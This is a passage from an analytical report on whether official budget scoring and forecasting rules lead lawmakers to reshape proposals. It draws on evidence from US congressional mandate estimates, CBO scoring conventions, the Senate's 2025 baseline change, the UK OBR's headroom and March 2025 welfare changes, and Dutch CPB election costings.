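| 2000 | 3 (0.4%) | 6 (0.9%) |
| 2001 | 4 (1.0%) | 18 (4.6%) |
| 2002 | 6 (0.9%) | 19 (2.9%) |
| 2003 | 7 (1.1%) | 24 (3.9%) |
| 2004 | 9 (1.6%) | 14 (2.5%) |
| 2005 | 6 (1.2%) | 22 (4.4%) |

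In 2001, when only the first five rows of data were available, Gullo and Gordon wrote that the share of bills above the thresholds had "declined steadily". They judged the law effective in drawing attention to costs and getting Congress to reduce them. The share of bills containing any mandate had stayed fairly constant. One would expect this combination if drafters were keeping their policies and trimming the costs.

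"Steadily" was an overstatement even then. The private-sector share barely moved between 1997 and 1999, so its whole decline came from a high first year and a low last one. The 1996 figures include a backlog of bills already waiting for a vote when CBO started. The counts are also less reliable than they look, because the same mandate can appear in several bills. Over the ten years, the 64 bills above the threshold for governments contained only 27 separate mandates, and the 197 above the private-sector threshold contained 81. One popular idea that four or five sponsors put in separate bills could noticeably change a year's total.

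The trend reversed over the next five years. From 2001 to 2005, CBO found 32 proposals above the threshold for governments, the same number as in the first five years, although it reviewed fewer proposals. It found 97 above the threshold for the private sector, compared with 100 in the first five years. The share above the threshold for governments was slightly higher in 2004 than in 1996.

In 2012, according to *A Review of CBO's Activities in 2012* (2013), a CBO summary reposted by Bond Case Briefs, two of 428 bills (0.5 percent) were above the threshold for governments and 14 (3.3 percent) were above the one for the private sector. The first percentage is close to the low reached in 2000, and the second to the average for 1996 to 2005. A single later year can't establish a trend, but these numbers look more like fluctuation than like a Congress gradually learning to avoid costly mandates.

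The private-sector numbers also offer a rough comparison. Only bills that burdened governments faced a point of order for being too expensive, so if that threat had caused the early decline, those bills should have declined more. But between 1996 and 2000 the share above the threshold fell by about 72 percent for governments and 85 percent for the private sector. Something else was probably involved, such as a change in what Congress was working on. The private-sector bills aren't a proper control group, though, because CBO published the costs of both kinds of mandate, and a high cost estimate can embarrass a bill's sponsors even without a rule.

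The law may still have lowered the number of costly mandates as soon as it passed and kept it low, but a series that starts in 1996 would not show that drop. There is no matching series for earlier years. CBO produced more than 7,000 estimates of costs to state and local governments between 1982 and 1995, but under an older law that covered a wider range of effects and used a threshold of $200 million a year.

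#### Mandates that Congress made cheaper

The better evidence comes from individual bills in which a known estimate came before a known change. By the end of 2000, Congress had amended nine mandates before enactment so that they fell below a threshold, four of them on governments and five on the private sector. Gullo and Gordon thought CBO's information had clearly played a role in many of these changes. Their examples include a requirement to show Social Security numbers on driver's licences, a temporary ban on certain internet taxes, and a farm bill's rules on the contents of milk. However, the judgement about what caused the changes is CBO's own, and CBO isn't impartial about its influence.

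By 2005 the number of amended mandates had reached 14, but all five additions were on the private sector. Of the nine costly mandates on governments that Congress enacted in some form, it first cut four below the threshold. For the private sector, it cut 10 of 39. Congress therefore cut a larger share of the mandates on governments, where a point of order was possible. This is what one would expect if the rule mattered, but with only nine cases the difference could easily be chance.

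Two of the subjects came up again in 2004, and Congress legislated on both even though members had the cost estimates. It passed another temporary ban on taxing internet services, which CBO expected to cost states and localities at least $300 million through 2007. It also set standards for driver's licences and other identity documents that would cost states and localities more than $100 million over five years, and later provided $40 million towards the cost of meeting the standards.

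A sharper test would look for a cluster of mandates costing slightly less than $50 million and a gap just above, which should appear if drafters were aiming for the threshold. This is hard to check because the law requires CBO to give a dollar estimate only for mandates that exceed the threshold. For cheaper ones, CBO can just say that the cost would be below it.

#### Estimates that leave no record

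The counts also leave out CBO's informal work. Committee staff sometimes asked CBO, before a committee vote, whether a proposal contained a mandate and whether it would cross a threshold. If it would, and they changed the text to bring it under, the table would count the bill as one of the many below the threshold.

The published counts could miss a lot, because CBO answers thousands of informal requests each year. If most of the trimming happens during those informal exchanges, the counts could stay flat even while the thresholds were changing many bills.

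### Costs outside the definition

Some of the costs could also have moved into forms that the law doesn't count. The biggest exception is for conditions attached to federal money. An order from Congress that schools test every pupil is a mandate, but a grant offered on condition that they do so generally isn't, because schools can refuse the grant.

In practice, states may not feel able to refuse the money. In *A Review of CBO's Activities Under the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act* (2005), Elizabeth Robinson, then CBO's deputy director, told a Senate subcommittee that states often cited the No Child Left Behind Act, which required them to design and run statewide tests. She said the federal government was providing about $36 billion for elementary and secondary education that year, most of it authorised under that act and a law on the education of disabled children. A state could avoid the duties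 only by giving up its share.

The law excludes other costs for different reasons. The Help America Vote Act of 2002 imposed expensive requirements on states, but CBO did not estimate them as mandates because the law exempts bills that enforce constitutional rights. In 1997 CBO reviewed a proposal to cap federal Medicaid spending per person and decided that it was not a mandate either, because states could make up the lost money by dropping optional benefits such as prescription drugs.

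Drafters can also stay under the thresholds by changing a duty's timing. The thresholds apply to each year separately, so a duty that costs states $120 million in one year would exceed a $50 million threshold, but phasing it in at $40 million a year for three years would keep it under.

These examples show that drafters could have shifted costs elsewhere, but not that they did. Gullo and Gordon counted more than 450 bills between 1996 and 2000 that would have imposed grant conditions and similar costs on governments. Most of the costs were small, and without an earlier count we can't tell whether such bills had become more common. Stronger evidence would be a bill that started as an order and became a grant condition after CBO flagged it.

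Even that wouldn't always be gaming. The law's supporters wanted Congress to pay for what it asked states to do, and a grant that covers the full cost does that. It would be gaming if the grant covered little of the cost and states couldn't realistically turn it down, because they would then carry much the same burden as before.

### Bills that change for other reasons

A change that follows an estimate is not always a response to it, as a state audit in Kansas shows. Kansas prepares a cost estimate, called a fiscal note, when a legislator introduces a bill. State agencies often have only a few days to prepare the numbers, and nobody has to update the note if the bill changes. The state's budget office issued about 600 notes per session between 2018 and 2022, and officials said that legislators asked for an updated note only six or seven times a session.

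Kansas Legislative Post Audit's *Evaluating Whether Fiscal Notes Include Accurate and Reasonable Estimates*, an audit legislators authorised in 2023, compared the fiscal notes for ten enacted bills with what the laws actually cost or raised. It counted a note as accurate if the estimate was within 20 percent, or within a few thousand dollars, of the actual figure. Seven of the ten notes were inaccurate. The estimating agency's method was the main problem in only one of them, for a bill on commercial driver's licences, where officials had spread the costs evenly over 20 years although more of them came early.

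In four of the seven, the main reason was that legislators had amended the bill after the note came out. One bill, for example, let people sue the state for wrongful imprisonment. Amendments limited the yearly payments and most legal fees, so the law cost less than the note had predicted. Two others differed because of what happened after the bills passed. An agency hired a part-time suicide prevention coordinator instead of a full-time one, and fewer than five taxpayers claimed a credit that officials had expected to cost $1.7 million a year.

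The auditors chose their bills partly for variety, including in whether legislators had amended them, so four out of seven isn't an estimate of how often amendments make notes wrong. The audit still shows that comparing a forecast with the outcome is a fair test of the forecaster only if the bill stayed the same. It also shows that Kansas legislators changed these bills substantially, usually without a new estimate to guide them. Legislatures often amend bills for reasons unrelated to a score, so some of the 14 mandates that Congress made cheaper might have become cheaper anyway.

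A statistical comparison of the scores of bills that pass and bills that fail would have the opposite problem, because it could understate the scores' influence. If committees revised every bill in private until its score was acceptable, all the published scores would be acceptable and would hardly predict which bills pass, even though scores had shaped every bill.

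## Recalculated scores: what the rules leave out

Counting bills misses proposals that nobody drafted because they would have scored badly. Another approach is to score a proposal twice, first under the official rules and then with one rule changed. Suppose Congress considers spending another $100 million on catching fraud in federal health programmes, and CBO expects each dollar to save about $1.50. Under the official rules, which leave out those savings, the bill costs $100 million. If the savings counted, the bill would reduce the deficit by about $50 million, which its sponsors could use to pay for something else.

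The second score shows that the rule puts this bill at a disadvantage. The bill might still have failed without the rule, because members may dislike the bill for other reasons. The comparison works only if the analyst changes the rule and keeps the predictions the same. If the analyst also assumes that each dollar spent saves $5, the difference between the scores mostly reflects a disagreement between forecasters.

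### Savings from better enforcement

The fraud example comes from Scott Levy's *Spending Money To Make Money* (2018). Levy interviewed thirteen current and former budget staff about the two guidelines responsible. Guideline 14 denies credit for savings when a law funds administration directly, and guideline 3 does the same for money that Congress appropriates each year.

The practice is older than CBO, but CBO once made an exception. In 1986 Congress planned a large funding increase for the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), and CBO credited the bill with more than $2.3 billion of extra revenue in the first year. The IRS could never document the gain. Congress's auditors later found that CBO had relied on the IRS's own projections, which were inflated because they didn't allow enough time to hire and train staff. Guideline 3 followed in 1990. Members then began to fund administration outside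 the annual appropriations. Guideline 3 didn't apply to that funding, so the Budget Committees added guideline 14 in 1997 to cover it.

Levy quotes CBO's explanation that the guidelines exist largely to avoid "crediting uncertain potential savings as offsets against very certain up-front spending". This worry is reasonable, because if Congress hires auditors and immediately spends the money they are supposed to recover, but they recover nothing, the deficit grows by both the cost of the auditors and the additional spending.

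Levy argues that these scoring rules lead Congress to underfund enforcement. Under a spending limit, money for auditors has to come from things voters like more, and the score doesn't count the money that auditors recover. Congress cut the IRS's budget by 15 percent between 2010 and 2016. Checking whether people still qualify for disability benefits saves about $3 for each extra dollar spent, yet in 2014 the Social Security Administration had a backlog of 900,000 such reviews. CBO does count the savings when a bill gives an agency a new legal power, but not when it funds more use of an existing one. Drafters looking for savings therefore have a reason to grant powers that agencies lack the staff to use.

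It is less clear how much of the underfunding the guidelines cause, and some of Levy's own evidence points to another cause. Since 1990 Congress has sometimes used cap adjustments. If the appropriations committees give an enforcement programme a set basic amount, they can add more money without the extra counting against their spending limit. For the health fraud programme in 2014, the basic amount was $311 million and the extra was $329 million. Congress provided $294 million, which was $17 million too little, and gave up the whole $329 million. The next year it provided exactly $311 million and took all the extra. The extra money would not have displaced any other programme, so scoring can't have been the only obstacle.

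Levy acknowledges that tax enforcement wins few votes and that funding the IRS may lose some. Levy's answer is to let the savings count, because interest groups would then lobby for auditors so that the savings could pay for their own programmes, a reason that a cap adjustment never gave them. Levy would repeal the relevant parts of both guidelines and have CBO count these savings only when they are "significant and well documented".

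CBO already applies a demanding standard of evidence elsewhere. In 2002 it found too little evidence that better access to prescription drugs reduces Medicare's other costs, and it credited no such savings to the drug benefit that Congress passed the next year. It began counting them in 2012, after eight new papers. A similar standard would have excluded the 1986 estimate. It would be harder to apply to a very large increase in auditors, because good evidence on what auditors recover now may be a poor guide to what the next ten thousand would recover.

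As worded, guideline 14 forbids crediting revenue gains but allows counting revenue losses, so giving the IRS money and taking it away both count as raising the deficit. CBO officially scored the nearly $80 billion that Congress gave the IRS in 2022 as a cost. In October 2023 it estimated that taking back $25 billion of that money would lose $48.8 billion in revenue and add $23.8 billion to deficits, according to the Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Why are Changes to IRS Funding Always Scored as Increasing the Deficit?* (2023).

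The second half of this rule can be useful. In 2023 House Republicans proposed to pay for $14.3 billion in aid, mostly to Israel, by cancelling $14.3 billion of IRS funding. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, in *CBO: Israel Supplemental Costs $27 Billion*, reported that CBO scored the cancellation as a net cost of $12.5 billion, which nearly doubled the cost of the bill.

### Sarin's four cases

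The legal scholar Natasha Sarin has made the most ambitious attempt to measure what the rules leave out. She examines four proposals but gives alternative scores in dollars for only two.

| Proposal | Official estimate | Sarin's alternative | What drives the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the top tax rate on long-term capital gains to 25 percent | Raises $123.4 billion over ten years | Between a gain of $557.5 billion and a loss of $1.1 billion | How far investors put off selling |
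| Make the 2021 child tax credit permanent | Costs $1.25 trillion over ten years | No alternative score; an outside estimate that child poverty costs the economy nearly 4 percent of GDP a year | Whether benefits to children count |
| Give the IRS $80 billion | A cost only; CBO separately expects about $200 billion in revenue | About $1.1 trillion or $1.7 trillion in revenue by year 10 | Returns to enforcement, and how many people it deters from cheating |
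| Admit more highly skilled immigrants (2022) | Costs $3.4 billion over ten years | No alternative score | Whether effects on productivity count |

#### Capital gains

Investors owe capital gains tax only when they sell, so a higher rate gives them a reason to wait. Heirs never pay tax on gains from before they inherited, which makes waiting more attractive. Economists measure this response with an elasticity. The Joint Committee on Taxation uses about −0.7, so raising the rate by a tenth, from 20 to 22 percent for example, would shrink taxable gains by roughly 7 percent.

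Sarin reran the score with a range of values from published studies. At −0.72, an estimate based on tax returns from 1999 to 2008, the increase raises about $101 billion. Two of the economists behind that estimate later allowed taxpayers more time to respond and favoured −0.6. On Sarin's figures, the increase would then raise between $148 billion and $201 billion.

This is a disagreement about a prediction. The only convention involved is the budget rules' requirement that scorekeepers publish a single number. Douglas Elmendorf, a former CBO director, has defended the practice, arguing that people who see a range quote whichever end suits them. But with a single number, members may drop a tax increase for raising too little when it could easily raise 50% more than estimated.

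#### The child tax credit

In 2021 Congress raised the child tax credit for one year and paid it in full to families too poor to owe income tax. The Joint Committee estimated that making the change permanent would cost $1.25 trillion over ten years, plus $113 billion because some parents would work less. The committee said its estimate left out any long-run benefits of reducing child poverty.

Those benefits may be large. The Census Bureau found that child poverty fell by 46 percent in 2021, and Sarin reports that the larger credit accounted for most of the drop. But the estimate that child poverty costs nearly 4 percent of GDP can't be turned into a score for the credit, because the economists could not separate the effects of low income from those of bad schools, neighbourhoods and everything else that goes with poverty. Much of the gain would also go to the children rather than to the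 Treasury, so even a perfect budget score would leave that part out.

Congress let the larger credit lapse. Opponents cited its cost. But Senator Joe Manchin, whose vote the Democrats needed, also wanted a work requirement, and a different score would not have met that objection.

#### Tax enforcement

The $80 billion is officially scored as a cost, although CBO's own forecast of about $200 billion in revenue implies a net gain of about $120 billion. The whole difference comes from Guideline 14, which is a scoring convention and not part of the forecast.

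Sarin's larger figures depend on different predictions. One is that enforcement also deters cheating, and that deterrence raises either as much revenue as enforcement itself or three times as much. Deterrence explains only part of the gap, because calculating backwards from the two totals gives roughly $730 billion without it, still more than three times CBO's figure. Sarin also assumes that from the third year each dollar spent on enforcement staff brings in a steady $5, while CBO expects returns to fall as the IRS runs out of easy cases.

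CBO applies the same logic to cuts. In *How Changes in Funding for the IRS Affect Revenues*, it estimates that cancelling $5 billion of IRS funding would lose only $5.2 billion in revenue, but cancelling $20 billion would lose $44 billion, because the IRS would drop its least productive work first. Sarin objects that returns can hardly be diminishing much when the IRS has fewer revenue agents than at any time since the Second World War. This objection is fair for the first few thousand new agents but weaker for the last ones hired.

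The article also claims that over twenty years the revenue could be more than 25 times CBO's estimate. The comparison isn't fair, because CBO's revenue stops when the $80 billion runs out, while Sarin assumes the IRS will still have money to maintain its new staff and computers.

#### Skilled immigration and dynamic scoring

A dynamic score is an estimate that includes a bill's effect on the size of the whole economy. For the 2017 tax cuts, the conventional score was a $1.9 trillion increase in deficits, and the dynamic score was $1.4 trillion. House rules now require estimates of major bills, other than annual appropriations, to include these effects. A bill is major if its gross budgetary effect is at least 0.25 percent of GDP, or tens of billions of dollars, in some year.

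A visa bill is far too small to qualify for a recalculated score, even if it would noticeably raise productivity. CBO does sometimes count the taxes that new immigrants would pay, and on that basis it estimated that a 2014 bill to admit more skilled workers would save $110 billion. But it doesn't normally include the effect of immigrants' ideas and businesses on everyone else's wages. In 2022 the House passed a bill that would have exempted people with science and engineering doctorates from the limits on green cards, but Congress later dropped the exemption. A congressional source told *Forbes* that the House Rules Committee had refused to allow a vote on the measure because CBO put its cost at $1 billion over ten years.

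Sarin's explanation is that Republicans fought for dynamic scoring of tax cuts and Democrats never did the same for spending. But the size threshold has a practical basis, since dynamic estimates take a lot of work and CBO handles hundreds of bills a year.

#### The choice of cases

Sarin, who worked on IRS funding at the Treasury under President Biden, calls the article a "call-to-arms". It argues that the rules systematically work against progressive policy, and supports this with four proposals that mostly appeal to progressives. The arithmetic can still be right despite the political aim, but four hand-picked cases aren't enough to show that the bias is systematic.

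Conservatives object to some of the conventions too. The Mercatus Center, a free-market institute, also criticises guidelines 3 and 14, arguing that they encourage waste and fraud. Romina Boccia of the libertarian Cato Institute objected to a convention that makes extending tax cuts look expensive. In testimony to the House Budget Committee, Boccia (2024) called it unrealistic to assume that temporary tax cuts will expire, and asked CBO to score bills against a baseline closer to what Congress usually does. The conventions put a variety of options at a disadvantage, and it would take a much broader set of recalculations to tell which side loses more.

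### Preventive health care

The ten-year window has critics in both parties. Representative Diana DeGette, a Colorado Democrat, once proposed that Medicare and Medicaid cover help with quitting smoking, and CBO told her this would raise costs. DeGette thought it would save money later by preventing cancer and other disease. She and Michael Burgess, a Texas Republican, sponsored a bill that would let senior members of the health and budget committees request estimates for preventive care that cover up to 30 years. According to Roll Call's *Lawmakers push changes to CBO scoring for preventive health*, the House Budget Committee approved the bill 30 to 0 in February 2024, and the sponsors then sought a vote in the full House.

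Committees can already request estimates that cover a longer period but rarely do. DeGette's office said that without a formal process, a second estimate can leave a committee arguing about which one to use.

A longer window improves a programme's score only if prevention eventually saves money, and often it doesn't. Suppose a screening test costs $100 and finds one treatable cancer in every 1,000 people, so that finding each cancer costs $100,000. Unless early treatment saves more than that, the programme loses money over 10 years or over 30. CBO's director, Phillip Swagel, has also pointed out that false positives cost money and that people who live longer may cost the government more. Some programmes could therefore score worse over 30 years than over 10 because they help people live longer.

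Charlie Ellsworth, a former Senate budget aide, told Roll Call that Congress should judge health policy mainly by whether people live longer and healthier lives. That seems right for screening. If a test is worth $100,000 per cancer found, the case for it doesn't depend on the length of the budget window, and its supporters would do better to defend the cost than to hope a longer-term estimate will eliminate it.

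### The Senate's change of baseline in 2025

The recalculations so far were arguments from outside. In 2025 Senate leaders had the power to recalculate a score officially, and they used it.

Many of the 2017 tax cuts were due to expire at the end of 2025. Under the 1985 law that governs CBO's baseline, extending them counted as a new cost, as extending the 2001 cuts had. Lindsey Graham, the Republican chairman of the Senate Budget Committee, adopted a different baseline in which the cuts continued, so extending them counted as costing nothing.

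This mattered because the tax part of the bill had to pass two tests to qualify for reconciliation and avoid the need for 60 votes. It could add no more than $1.5 trillion to deficits over ten years and nothing in later years. *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance* (Swagel, 2025), prepared at the request of Senator Jeff Merkley, a Democrat, gives the tax provisions' results on each test. Fortune (2025) reported the totals for the whole bill, and the House Budget Committee Democrats (2025) reported the totals for the law as enacted.

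| | Against CBO's baseline | Against the Senate's baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Tax provisions, 2025–2034 | Add nearly $3.5 trillion | Save $0.3 trillion |
| Tax provisions, after 2034 | Add to deficits | Do not add to deficits |
| Whole Senate bill, 2025–2034 | Adds nearly $3.3 trillion | Saves $507.6 billion |
| Enacted law, 2025–2034 | Adds $3.38 trillion | Saves $380 billion |

The tax provisions failed both tests against one baseline and passed both against the other. In The Hill's *CBO says tax piece of GOP megabill could violate Senate Byrd Rule*, Senate Majority Leader John Thune said section 312 of the Congressional Budget Act gave Graham the authority "to determine baseline numbers for spending and revenue". Enforcing the budget rules is the Budget Committees' job. Democrats objected that the bill broke the Byrd rule, the Senate rule behind the test for later years.

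Boccia had made a serious argument for the Senate's baseline the year before. Congress usually extends popular tax cuts, so a baseline that ends them is a poor forecast. It also rewards drafters for writing false end dates, as they did in 2001. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, Russ Vought, the White House budget director, said that critics were misleading the public by not assuming that current tax law would continue.

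Changing the assumption about expiry between two bills can leave part of a tax cut's cost out of both scores. Suppose Congress passes a tax cut worth $100 billion a year for eight years, then makes it permanent. If scorekeepers always assume that temporary cuts expire, the first bill scores at $800 billion and the second at $1 trillion. If they always assume that the cuts continue, the first scores at $1 trillion and the second at zero, so Congress sees a full decade's cost at the start. Either method is defensible. But if they assume expiry for the first bill and continuation for the second, the scores are $800 billion and zero, and neither includes the cost after year eight. The expiry dates in the 2017 tax law lowered its score, and in 2025 the Senate stopped assuming that the cuts would expire.

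The House Democrats also called the assumptions "internally inconsistent". The 2025 law includes temporary tax breaks, such as those for tips and overtime pay, and their end dates held down its score in the usual way. CBO estimated that making ten of the law's temporary provisions permanent would add another $858 billion to deficits, according to the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank. A future Congress could extend them using the Senate's method again, and the extension would also score as free.

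Under CBO's baseline, Republicans would have had to shrink the tax provisions by nearly $2 trillion and keep the rest from adding to deficits after 2034. They would probably have written another set of tax cuts with an end date. Instead they changed the baseline and left the bill as it was, so this wasn't gaming in the sense of adjusting a proposal to improve its forecast. The text also reflected their intentions more accurately than the 2001 law's did, because the cuts they meant to be permanent were written as permanent. But the $1.5 trillion limit no longer restrained the largest item in the bill.

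CBO published its two estimates of the Senate bill a day apart, so senators could see both before they voted. For the separate pay-as-you-go statute, CBO (2025) used its own baseline again and estimated that the enacted law would increase the deficit.

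## Comparison with the British and Dutch forecasting offices

Most of the evidence so far comes from Congress, where detailed budget rules give CBO's scores their force. There is evidence that politicians in Britain and the Netherlands also adjust their plans to fit official forecasts. Both countries have respected forecasters but very different rules, which suggests that rules like those in Congress are not the whole explanation. The British finance minister chooses the limit and can change it. Dutch parties volunteer their election plans for costing, and no limit applies.

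### Britain's fiscal rules and headroom

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which has about 50 staff, has forecast Britain's economy and public finances since 2010. Government departments estimate what their own policies will cost, and the OBR questions them until it can certify each estimate as "reasonable and central". It then reports whether the government is on course to meet its fiscal rules, which are limits that the chancellor of the exchequer, the finance minister, sets on borrowing and debt.

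The main fiscal rule that Rachel Reeves adopted as chancellor in 2024 required taxes to cover day-to-day spending, but not investment, by the financial year 2029–30. In October 2024 the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) forecast that taxes would exceed day-to-day spending by £9.9 billion that year. This was Reeves's headroom, the margin by which the OBR expects the government to meet a rule.

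This margin was small compared with the £31.3 billion that chancellors since 2010 had left themselves on average, according to the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2025). Over the previous ten forecasts, the OBR had revised its estimate of borrowing in the final year by an average of £19.4 billion before counting new policies, so an ordinary revision could easily eliminate the margin.

### The Spring Statement of March 2025

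Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) prepares each forecast in rounds. The first are "pre-measures" forecasts, which leave out new policies and show the chancellor how much room there is for them. The later "post-measures" forecasts include the policies the Treasury (the finance ministry) has sent. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), Richard Hughes, then the OBR's chair, told MPs that there are normally three pre-measures rounds and two post-measures rounds. He said that the Treasury sometimes revises its policies after the first post-measures round because it dislikes the fiscal result or the effects on jobs or investment.

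The OBR's timetable for March 2025 allows an unusually exact reconstruction:

| Date (2025) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 and 19 February | The OBR sends Reeves its first two fiscal forecasts without new policies |
| 5 March | The Treasury sends an initial package of policies |
| 10 March | The OBR sends an early forecast that includes the package |
| 12 March | The Treasury sends the final version of policies that could affect the economic forecast |
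| 18 March | The OBR sends a near-final fiscal forecast; the government publishes its welfare plans |
| 19 March | The Treasury sends its final decisions |
| 21 March | The OBR completes the forecast |
| 26 March | Reeves delivers the Spring Statement |

Without new policies, the OBR now expected a deficit of £4.1 billion in 2029–30, mostly because the government's debt had become more expensive to service. Reeves only had to close that gap to comply with the rule, but her policies improved the balance by £14.0 billion, which brought headroom back to £9.9 billion. In *Spring Statement 2025*, a talk for the Institute for Fiscal Studies, Paul Johnson (2025) pointed out that the October and March margins were within £2 million of each other, and he found it hard to believe that this was a fluke.

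An MP asked Hughes whether the Treasury had requested a balancing figure. Hughes said no, and explained that the Treasury understands the OBR's models well enough to know how the forecast will respond to a policy. The Treasury could therefore aim for a number without the OBR's help. It seems to have treated the previous margin of £9.9 billion as a limit of its own, though the fiscal rule did not require that figure.

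#### The late welfare changes

The welfare plans published on 18 March made it harder to qualify for personal independence payment, a benefit that helps disabled people with extra costs. They also halved the health supplement for new claimants of universal credit, the main means-tested benefit. The government said the package would save about £5 billion a year by 2030.

Eight days later, the BBC's *Reeves squeezes benefits as 2025 growth forecast halved* reported that the government had extended the cuts after the OBR found they would save less than ministers expected. The health supplement for new claimants would now be frozen after being halved, and the standard rate of universal credit would rise by £1 a week less than planned. The OBR estimated that the revised package would save £4.8 billion.

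The savings from the original package are less clear. Some press reports said that the OBR had put them at £3.4 billion, which would make the late changes worth £1.4 billion. This may be a mix-up, because Reeves (2025), in *Spring Statement 2025 speech*, gave £3.4 billion as the amount left from the £4.8 billion after £1.4 billion of spending on employment support and administration.

Rough arithmetic also suggests a smaller change. More than 6.5 million families receive universal credit, so £1 a week from each comes to about £340 million a year. The OBR expected about 800,000 people to be on the lower health supplement by 2029–30. Freezing it at £50 a week instead of raising it with prices would save perhaps £5 a week per person, or another £210 million a year. Together, the two changes come to about £550 million.

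The order of events is clearer than the amounts. *Government Departments* (Livermore, 2025), a written answer from a Treasury minister, confirmed that the OBR had certified an initial package and that the Treasury changed these two benefits after the certification deadline. Most of the American cases lack a comparable record of an earlier version, an official estimate and a revision within a few weeks.

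Johnson doubted the obvious alternative explanation, that the government had a good policy reason for the extra cuts. He thought the original cuts were defensible as a response to the steep rise in claims, regardless of the fiscal rule, but he found it hard to see why a government that had just decided to halve the supplement should also freeze it a week later.

Paying people less does reduce spending, which the rule is meant to control, so these cuts were not gaming. But the change had little to do with what claimants needed. The OBR put the chance of meeting the rule at only 54 percent even with £9.9 billion of headroom, so another half a billion pounds made almost no difference to whether the government would meet it. Hughes compared forecasting the balance this precisely to asking someone on average earnings to predict their income and spending in five years' time to the nearest £200.

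#### Timing, investment and missing details

Other parts of the package come closer to gaming the forecast. The government cut planned day-to-day spending by departments in 2029–30 by £3.6 billion. It had not yet begun to set detailed budgets for that year, and Johnson expected it to top the money up later. In that case the cut would have improved the forecast without reducing actual spending.

The rule may also have influenced defence policy. The government presented a cut in overseas aid as paying for more defence spending. Day-to-day spending, which counts against the rule, made up £3.2 billion of the aid cut but only £0.6 billion of the defence increase, so the swap improved the balance by £2.6 billion. More than 90 percent of the extra defence money was for investment, compared with about 35 percent of the existing defence budget. Johnson said he had no idea whether this was the right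 choice militarily, but the contrast made him wonder whether the fiscal rules had affected it.

A government can also influence a forecast by deciding when to supply the details. The OBR doesn't score a policy until it is specific enough, and Hughes said that governments have sometimes kept plans vague for this reason. The OBR's March 2025 forecast included planning reforms that would make it easier to build houses. According to the Treasury's *Spring Statement 2025* (2025), the economic effects of government policies, mainly these reforms, added £3.1 billion to headroom. The OBR left out the employment rights bill because too many details were unsettled. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, suggested that there must be some gaming in the timing of policies, and Hughes said he didn't know.

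A plausible innocent explanation is that the government had finalised the planning reforms in December, while Parliament was still amending the employment bill. But missing details were not the only obstacle. In October 2026, after the employment bill had passed, the OBR judged that the law would probably harm the economy but still considered the size of the effect too uncertain to include.

The OBR counted 15 occasions since 2010 when its forecast of final-year borrowing had worsened, and found that governments had offset all the extra borrowing on only five. This does not show how often governments respond to forecasts as closely as in March 2025, because a government can restore its headroom without offsetting all the extra borrowing. The March 2025 package restored the headroom in full but offset only about three-quarters of the extra borrowing.

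### Welfare and the fiscal rules after March 2025

After Labour MPs rebelled, the government abandoned much of the planned welfare saving. City AM's *The Leaky War* put the abandoned savings at £6 billion. That is more than the whole March package was supposed to save, so the figure presumably includes other reversals. By 31 October 2025, the OBR's last forecast before new policy measures showed headroom of £4.2 billion. Subtracting the £6 billion, and another £3 billion for ending the two-child limit on benefits, leaves a shortfall of £4.8 billion.

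In the November 2025 budget, Reeves more than doubled the headroom, to about £22 billion. This figure is calculated from the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published in October, which puts the latest margin at £15 billion, £7 billion less than at that budget. The larger margin raised the estimated chance of meeting the rule only to 59 percent, but it meant that a small revision to the forecast would no longer put the government in breach.

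The OBR also stopped testing the government against its fiscal rules at every forecast. A bad spring forecast can still embarrass a chancellor, but it no longer includes an official pass or fail. The OBR (2026) describes the final chapter of its March 2026 forecast as covering risks and a range of measures of whether the public finances are sustainable. The equivalent chapter a year earlier tested the government against its targets. According to the October 2026 outlook, the last formal test was at the November 2025 budget.

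The process changed again for the October 2026 budget. In recent years the OBR had shared each forecast round as it finished, but this time, at the Treasury's request, it shared only one pre-measures forecast. The Treasury also asked for a longer gap between the end of the pre-measures economic forecast and publication, to give ministers more time to make decisions after seeing the final numbers. The main rule applied to the fifth year of the forecast in March 2025 and now applies to the third, but the target year is still 2029–30. From the next spending review, departments will need detailed budgets for the year in which the rule applies, which should make it harder to meet the rule with cuts that nobody has planned.

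The Treasury still made last-minute changes, altering one policy after the deadline for certifying costs and two others after the OBR had finished its economic forecast. But the government, which by then had a new chancellor, let headroom fall from £22 billion to £15 billion. The larger margin may have made the exact number less important. The fall could also reflect the new chancellor's priorities, or a rise in energy prices that made further cuts or tax rises unattractive.

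### Dutch election costings

The Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis (CPB) has costed political parties' plans before elections since 1986. Parties send it specific measures. CPB checks whether each is broadly legal and workable, estimates its effects against a shared baseline, and publishes all the parties' results together in *Keuzes in Kaart* ("Choices Charted"). The 2021 edition covered 1,457 measures from ten parties.

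No law requires parties to take part, and they don't have to meet a target, but they care how they compare with their rivals. Overvest, Meijerink and Messelink (2022), in *Evaluatie Keuzes in Kaart 2022-2025*, reviewed the 2021 edition for CPB. They interviewed representatives of seven parties and five ministries, four journalists and three outside experts. Several interviewees thought the exercise sometimes had an unwelcome influence on what parties submitted. Some said parties submitted measures they didn't really support, or held back ones they did.

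The evaluation doesn't count these cases, and it comes from CPB's own staff. But CPB has little reason to exaggerate a problem with its own work. It also argues that the problem is limited because party members and journalists can compare the costed measures with the published manifesto.

CPB defines gaming more broadly than this report does, to include any tailoring of a plan to produce better results in the model. Overvest and colleagues point out that such tailoring can be beneficial, because a plan that does well in an accurate model should also do well in reality. They object only when a party exploits an unrealistic feature of the model. Partly to prevent this, CPB presented the long-term economic effects in 2021 as arrows instead of numbers. Most interviewees thought the arrows were an improvement. Arrows also give parties less reason to chase a tiny gain, although they hide real differences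 between plans that get the same arrow.

The evaluation includes a rare example of a proposal that a party left out because of a scoring convention. CPB generally requires measures to be permanent unless they are temporary by nature. One party dropped a temporary measure because it understood from CPB's guidance that the measure wouldn't be allowed, then found that CPB had accepted the same measure from another party. The party had misunderstood the rule, but the rule still affected which options it proposed.

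CPB also influences plans before parties submit anything. It works with other Dutch planning agencies to publish studies that estimate the effects of possible policies. Before the 2021 election, these covered about 550 measures, and more than a third of them later appeared in the parties' costed plans. Parties may have copied them because a known estimate is safer than an unknown one. Many would probably have been obvious choices anyway, so the overlap alone doesn't show how much the studies influenced the plans.

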